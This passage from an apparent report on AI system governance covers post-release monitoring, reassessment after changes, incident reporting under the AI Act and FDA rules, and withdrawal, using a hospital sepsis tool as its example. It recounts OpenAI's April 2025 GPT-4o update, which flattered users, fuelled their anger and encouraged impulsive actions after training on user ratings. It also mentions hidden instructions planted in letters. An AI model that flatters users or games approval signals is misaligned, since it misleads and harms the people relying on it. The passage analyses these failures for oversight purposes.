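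Manufacturers seem to do worse. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after release. Some manufacturers may monitor their tools without such a plan, but their customers then can't know what is being monitored. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance would have manufacturers prepare a plan, but the draft is not binding.

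Many hospitals also have no outside provider to rely on for some of their models. Richwine and colleagues found that 55% of hospitals with predictive AI used at least some models they had developed themselves, which may often mean adapting a commercial one. Nobody can pool results from ten hospitals for those models, so each hospital has to wait months for its own evidence.

### Cost, alarm fatigue and privacy

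The cost of staff time probably explains much of this. If a nurse needs 20 minutes to decide from the records whether a patient had sepsis, reviewing all 10,000 admissions would take more than 3,300 hours a year, about two full-time jobs. The hospital will review a sample instead and accept slower answers. It may also be tempted to monitor what is easy to measure. It can check the number of alarms every morning, but only the number of patients whom both the tool and the staff missed measures the harm it wants to prevent, and that number takes months to establish.

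Adding more measures does not solve this, because each brings its own false alarms. Nurses already deal with two false sepsis alarms for every correct one, and the people who monitor the tool can become just as tired of false alarms. Before adding a measure, the hospital should ask what anyone would do differently if the measure passed its limit. If no one would do anything differently, the hospital can keep the data for later investigations and drop the alarm.

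Privacy limits how closely AI systems can be monitored. Conversations with a chatbot may include things that people would not tell a doctor, and reading a sample of them is an intrusion even if the purpose is safety. Developers can have software summarise groups of conversations so that no employee reads an individual one, but this makes rare problems harder to detect. Monitoring small groups of patients involves a similar trade-off. About five sepsis patients a month need an interpreter, so a monthly table for them, broken down by ward, could identify individuals. A yearly table would protect their privacy better but reveal problems later.

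### Models that the developer cannot watch

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. These developers cannot see how people use the models or whether they have removed the safeguards. One participant in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If a criminal runs one on a private computer, the developer has no conversations to sample, and outsiders can watch only for the effects of the misuse.

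If the sepsis tool's provider runs an open model on its own servers to read referral letters, no patient data go to the developer, and the model cannot change without the provider's knowledge. But the developer will not see a pattern of errors and warn its customers, as it might with a model it hosts. The provider has to do all the monitoring itself, and should include the cost of that work when it compares a free model with a commercial one.

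## Reassessing after changes and incidents, and withdrawing a system

A monitoring alarm is only one reason to reassess the sepsis tool. The provider may replace the model, the hospital may start using the tool on a new ward, or a patient may come to harm while every monitored measure is within its limit. Each time, somebody has to work out which earlier evidence still holds and whether the tool should keep running during the reassessment.

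### What "continual" means in practice

Continual assessment does not mean rerunning every test. In R-BED, published in November 2026, Srivastava divides the work into four activities.

| Activity | When | What it establishes | Example for the sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When evidence or an approval reaches its expiry date | Whether both are still current | The safety lead checks once a year that the study of nurses still describes the wards |
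| Continuous monitoring | Constantly to monthly, depending on the risk | Whether a measure has passed a limit set in advance | The hospital counts alarms every week |
| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly | Whether safeguards and monitors work when something fails | Staff cut the laboratory link one night |
| Event-triggered reassessment | After a change, an incident or a near miss | Whether particular evidence still holds | The provider installs a new model |

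Only the scheduled challenge tests whether the backup works. A year of monitoring without an alarm does not show this, because nobody may have needed the backup that year.

To decide what to repeat after a change, the provider needs a record for each piece of evidence. The record gives the version tested, an expiry date and the components on which the result depends. Srivastava then suggests these defaults:

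| How far the evidence depends on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Evidence is invalid |
| Partly | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. If the table requires a retest, the old result can support the existing approval until a fixed deadline, but it can't support new decisions. Evidence with no recorded dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so recording dependencies saves the provider work.

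Srivastava acknowledges that the table does not cover small changes that add up. Suppose the provider issues twelve monthly patches, and each lowers detection by half a percentage point. No single patch looks serious, but after a year detection has fallen from 80% to 74%, and the tool misses 156 patients a year instead of 120. The provider should therefore compare each version with both the previous version and the last one that passed the full set of tests.

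Nobody has yet tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions, and Srivastava describes its defaults as examples for each organisation to adjust. The idea is still sound, because a test result goes out of date only if something it depends on has changed.

### A list of triggers

Developers who follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models set their own trigger points, such as an increase in computing power. For a tool like the one in the hospital, a usable list might be:

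| Trigger | Example | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces its language model | Every result that depends on the model |
| New data | The laboratory reports a blood test in different units | Input checks and the detection rate |
| New tools or permissions | The tool may now order blood tests itself | What a wrong output or a hidden instruction could do |
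| New users or patients | Temporary nurses join the ward | Training, foreseeable misuse and results for the new group |
| New attack | Researchers find a way to hide instructions in scanned letters | The red-team tests |
| Incident or near miss | A nurse finds a very ill patient for whom no alarm sounded | Whether the risk file contains this scenario |
| New law or standard | A harmonised standard on risk management appears | Acceptance criteria and documents |
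| Monitoring alarm | The inputs drift past their limit | Whether performance has fallen too |

The hard part is making sure the right person hears about the event. A laboratory manager who changes the units has no reason to think of the sepsis tool. On the form that departments already fill in for such changes, the hospital could ask which other systems use the data.

### Three changes to the sepsis tool

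Suppose the hospital asks for a lower alert threshold, which raises detection from 80% to 85% of patients with sepsis and false alarms from 10% to 15% of patients without it. The change doesn't affect patients' risk scores, so the provider can recalculate both rates from the scores it stored during testing, without collecting new records.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases a year | 120 | 90 |
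| False alarms a year | 940 | 1,410 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 34% | 27% |
| Nurses' time spent on false alarms | 313 hours | 470 hours |

The study of nurses does need repeating. If staff still overlooked 10% of the missed cases before the second check, the estimate of serious harms from missed cases would fall from 1.5 to 1.1 a year. But if the extra false alarms took so much time that staff overlooked 14%, the estimate would rise to 1.6.

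The hospital also has to reset its monitoring. An average week would now bring 37 alarms instead of 27, so the old upper limit of 41 would produce a false warning about one week in five. The old control chart for detection uses steps suited to a tool that detects 80% of cases, so if detection later fell from 85% to 75%, the chart would take more than six months on average to give a warning.

A **new language model for reading notes** affects far more of the evidence. The provider has to repeat the tests of detection, shorthand, incomplete notes and hidden instructions, and should run the old and new versions on the same records. Suppose the old version detects 340 of 400 sepsis patients and the new one detects 344. The new version may have found 20 patients whom the old one missed, but failed to find 16 whom the old one detected. A clinician should read those 16 records. If most of these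 patients need an interpreter, the tool has become worse for them even though it detects more patients overall.

Using the tool in a **children's ward** doesn't change the software, but it invalidates most of the clinical evidence. A healthy baby's pulse would be alarming in an adult, so the tool might flag half the children there. The provider needs a new hazard analysis, tests on children's records and a trial with the ward's own staff. A ward that sees 20 children with sepsis a year would take 20 years to supply 400 cases, so the provider would have to find records from other hospitals.

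| Evidence | Lower threshold | New language model | Children's ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and false alarm rates | Recalculate | Repeat | Repeat with children |
| Effect of shorthand and missing data | Recalculate | Repeat | Repeat with children |
| Hidden instructions in letters | Brief check | Repeat | Keep |
| Network failure | Keep | Brief check | Rehearse on the ward |
| Nurses' response to alarms | Repeat | Repeat if the alarms differ much | Repeat |
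| Monitoring limits | Recalculate | Recalculate | Set new ones |

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The AI Act also requires a provider to have a system assessed again before it stays in use if it has been substantially modified. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a change counts as a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

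A high-risk system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current user will keep using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. The article exempts systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

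CERRE points to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer carrying out a new assessment of a modified product need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. Srivastava's approach is similar.

Using the sepsis tool on children would almost certainly be a substantial modification because its intended purpose covers only adults. The new threshold would probably not count as one if the original assessment covered a range of thresholds. The new language model is the hardest change to classify. CERRE treats a supplier replacing the underlying model as a borderline case and wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications.

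CERRE also describes a hospital with several AI systems in a chain. One estimates a patient's risk from surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward after the operation. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, as its declared plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. The second system now receives scores on a different scale from the one its provider tested, and may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither provider has made a substantial modification. Only the hospital can see the whole chain, so it needs its own rule that a change in any system that feeds another triggers a reassessment.

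Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes CERRE's paper, and they would benefit from a narrow definition. However, CERRE states that the views are the author's own, and the hospital example supports looking at more changes.

### Change control plans in the United States

The FDA lets a manufacturer obtain approval for a range of future changes together with the device. The agency published its final guidance on AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A plan sets out the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

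The sepsis tool's provider might write a plan to retrain the model twice a year on adult records from the same kinds of hospital. It would release a new version only if that version detected at least 80% of 400 sepsis cases reserved for testing, wrongly flagged at most 10% of other patients, and did no worse for patients who need an interpreter. If a version failed, the old one would stay in use. The plan would not cover use on a children's ward.

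| | AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All high-risk AI systems | Medical devices that use AI |
| Planned changes | Those in the initial conformity assessment | Those in a plan that the agency has reviewed |
| Guidance on planned changes | In preparation in June 2026 | Final, with a flowchart and example scenarios |
| Changes outside the plan | New assessment if they affect compliance or purpose | New application if the change is significant enough |

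Under both approaches, a provider benefits from planning changes in advance and has an incentive to describe them as broadly as possible. The FDA reviews each plan and can refuse it, whereas under Article 43 most providers of systems for the act's listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, carry out the conformity assessment themselves and so approve their own lists of future changes. An outside body will check the sepsis tool in the EU because it is a medical device, so the two approaches may turn out to be similar for this tool.

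Other countries may follow the American model. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has agreed on principles for such plans. The rules are less settled for generative AI. The FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on it in August, so a provider cannot yet be confident that a plan could cover a new language model for reading notes.

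### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

An update can pass its tests and still be a mistake, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it changed GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong in unusual detail.

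The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and newer data. Another added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so their ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

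| Check before launch | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | It measured approval in too little detail to show the problem |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers |
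| Safety tests that could block a launch | Did not block it | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |

The trial with users was weak evidence because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had partly trained the update on. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test whether or not its answers were good for them.

OpenAI later called its decision to launch "the wrong call". The testers were right this time, but the company does not report how often testers feel uneasy about harmless updates. Although a vague doubt would be a poor reason to cancel a launch, it was a good reason to delay this one for a few days and find out what the testers had noticed, particularly as staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time.

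The withdrawal went quickly:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began to release the update and finished the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
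- **Tuesday 29 April:** Free users had the old version back, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

Making a quick partial fix and then a slower complete one is sensible, but some people still used the faulty version for up to five days. Microsoft's 2022 rule required teams to state in advance how long a complete rollback would take. Following it would have revealed part of that delay before launch.

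OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if its only evidence was testers' impressions. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also promised to announce small updates, having said little about this one because it expected the effect to be subtle. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem after a computer outage. The most important promise was to block launches on testers' impressions alone if necessary, but outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI has since done so.

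### Handling an incident

Suppose the hospital's laboratory changes the units of a blood test, and the sepsis tool starts reading dangerous values as normal. Three weeks later, the tool raises no alarm for a patient with sepsis, and the patient dies. The provider and the hospital should then carry out five tasks.

1. **Contain.** The hospital tells every ward to screen patients by hand. Before anyone changes the tool, the provider saves a copy of it with its settings and logs.
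2. **Reproduce.** The provider runs the patient's record through the saved copy and gets no alarm. It then corrects only the units, and the alarm appears.
3. **Find the causes.** The units are the immediate cause. But the tool also had no check for implausible values, the laboratory told nobody, and a nurse had skipped a round.
4. **Correct the risk file.** The provider adds the scenario, revises its estimate and marks the tests that assumed correct units as out of date.
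5. **Report.** The provider informs the authority, and the hospital tells the patient's family.

The hospital also has to look for other patients the tool may have missed. It sees about 35 people with sepsis in three weeks. If the fault cut the detection rate from 80% to 40%, the tool will have missed about 21 of them instead of seven, and some may still be on the wards.

For serious cases, Srivastava also requires that someone outside the team that made the repair verify it, and that the organisation change at least one of its tests or other evaluation methods before closing the incident. The second requirement is useful because people tend to correct the one fault without changing the test that failed to find it.

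### Deadlines for reporting

Reporting comes last in the list but cannot wait for the other tasks. The European Commission's *Article 73*, which shows the AI Act as it stood after the amendments of July 2026, gives these limits for high-risk systems:

| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
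| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The time limits run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A hospital that waits a week before calling the provider may use up half of the time. Within these limits, the provider must report immediately once it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, suspicion of a link is enough. The provider can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

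The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The saved copy keeps the unaltered system available for that evaluation.

The act covers incidents that an AI system causes indirectly as well as directly. Under the Commission's draft guidance, this includes harm after a doctor relies on a system's wrong analysis (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*). The Commission was due to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025 but published only a draft the following month (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

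For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider would report the patient's death under medical device law, and would use Article 73 if it found that the tool unlawfully discriminated against patients who need an interpreter. It should prepare both procedures before an emergency so that it does not have to work out which law applies during one.

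artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the duty began. In practice, like the monitoring duty, it presumably has little effect until the high-risk rules start. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate template, which the Commission issued in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

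### What incident databases can and cannot show

Several public databases, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, collect accounts of harm from AI. The European Commission (2025) says in its draft guidance that it wants reports made under the act to match the OECD's framework where possible, which would make cases easier to compare across countries.

An incident database is a good source of scenarios for a hazard analysis because it can show that a kind of failure has happened somewhere. For example, a provider that finds a report of a similar tool failing after a change of units can promptly test its own tool for the same failure.

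It cannot show how common a failure is. Suppose a database holds 30 reports about one sepsis tool, which 300 hospitals use, and ten about another, which 20 hospitals use. The first has more reports, but the second has five times as many per hospital. If users of the first tool report one incident in 20 and users of the second report half, the ranking changes again:

| | Reports | Reports per hospital | Actual incidents per hospital |
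|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 30 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Second tool | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |

Incident databases do not record how many people use a system or what share of incidents those users report. Public databases that rely heavily on news stories also favour dramatic failures. A chatbot that insults a customer may make headlines, while a case of sepsis that nobody noticed may never be recorded as an AI incident. Srivastava therefore treats observed harm as a lower limit on the true amount. A lack of reports about a tool is poor evidence that it is safe.

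### Override, rollback and repair

Under the OECD principle, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system. Each of these should be designed and rehearsed in advance, because a hospital that first tries to switch off an AI tool during an emergency won't find the obstacles until then.

An override depends as much on the people who use it as on the button. Srivastava counts human oversight as a safeguard only if the person can block or reverse the action and the oversight has been tested with deliberate errors at a realistic workload. For example, a doctor who recognizes a false alarm but needs a manager's approval to dismiss it doesn't have an override.

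To make rollback possible, the provider has to keep the previous version in working order. If the hospital has changed its record system since, the old version may no longer read the data. It may also contain security flaws that the new version corrected. Regular drills reveal such problems, but even ten successes in ten drills are compatible with a true success rate of about 69%.

A repair, like any other change, can introduce a new fault. If the provider corrects the units by multiplying every value from the laboratory, the tool will misread any result that still arrives in the old units. The provider should rerun the failed case, a set of ordinary cases and the tests that depend on laboratory data before releasing the repair.

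### Withdrawing a system that people depend on

Switching off a faulty tool can do harm, even though it seems cautious. The table compares several situations for the sepsis tool, again with a quarter of overlooked patients assumed to suffer serious harm and the second check left out.

| Situation | Patients overlooked | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tool detects 80%, nurses overlook 10% of its misses | 12 | 3 |
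| Faulty tool detects 40%, nurses overlook 10% of its misses | 36 | 9 |
| No tool, nurses as alert as before the purchase | 60 | 15 |
| No tool, nurses out of practice overlook 20% of all cases | 120 | 30 |
| Faulty tool detects 40%, nurses trust it and overlook half of its misses | 180 | 45 |

A tool that detects only half the cases it used to can still be better than no tool if the nurses know about the fault and do their rounds. If they don't know, the outcome is the worst in the table. The hospital should first warn staff and restore full manual screening, then decide whether to switch the tool off. Nurses also need to practise screening without the tool while it is working well, or the hospital will become unable to manage without it.

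OpenAI encountered a different kind of dependence when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Some users had built their work around the older model, and others described the change as the loss of a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. In January 2026 it gave about two weeks' notice, and it retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though at ChatGPT's size that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

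The second withdrawal was better than the first because users had time to prepare, though two weeks is short for somebody who relies on a model for emotional support. Users' attachment to GPT-4o shows that withdrawing a model affects people's welfare, so a developer should assess the risk of withdrawing a model as well as the risk of releasing it. The protests do not prove that OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o. The company had reversed an update to the model in April because it pleased people too much, and a user's attachment to such a model is weak evidence that it is good for them.

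A plan for retiring the sepsis tool would specify the date and who will do the tool's work afterwards. The hospital would run the old and new arrangements side by side for a few weeks and check whether any other system uses the tool's scores. The provider would close its access to patient records, delete the data it no longer has a right to keep, and preserve the logs and a copy of the tool for later investigations.

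### Whether reassessment slows useful fixes

Companies object that repeated assessment delays improvements that would help people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned the FDA in October that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The Chamber represents manufacturers, but it also says that rules can be wrong "in either direction", and delaying a useful update does harm patients. If an update would raise the sepsis tool's detection from 80% to 85%, the tool would miss 2.5 more patients for every month the update was delayed.

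Skipping the assessment can also cause harm. For example, if a bad update lowers detection to 70% and the hospital takes four months to notice, 20 more patients will be missed.

| Length of assessment | Extra missed patients if the update is good | Assessment pays off if bad updates exceed |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.5 | 1 in 9 |
| One week | 0.6 | 1 in 36 |

This optimistically assumes that the assessment catches every bad update, but it still suggests that providers would gain more from speeding up assessments than from dropping them. Stored test records, a list of dependencies and a change plan agreed in advance all make assessments faster. For an urgent repair, the provider can run a short test, release the repair and complete the remaining tests by a fixed deadline.

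The other complaint is that reassessment turns into paperwork. Srivastava concedes that a record can satisfy every R-BED rule and still describe an unsafe system, and that nobody knows how much work the records would take at scale. One hypothesis for testing R-BED is that completing a record changes at least one decision or safeguard. A hospital can apply the same test to its own reviews. If two years of reviews have never led to a new limit, a delayed update or an extra check, either the tool is remarkably stable or the reviews have become a formality. A drill with a deliberate fault would help the hospital tell which.
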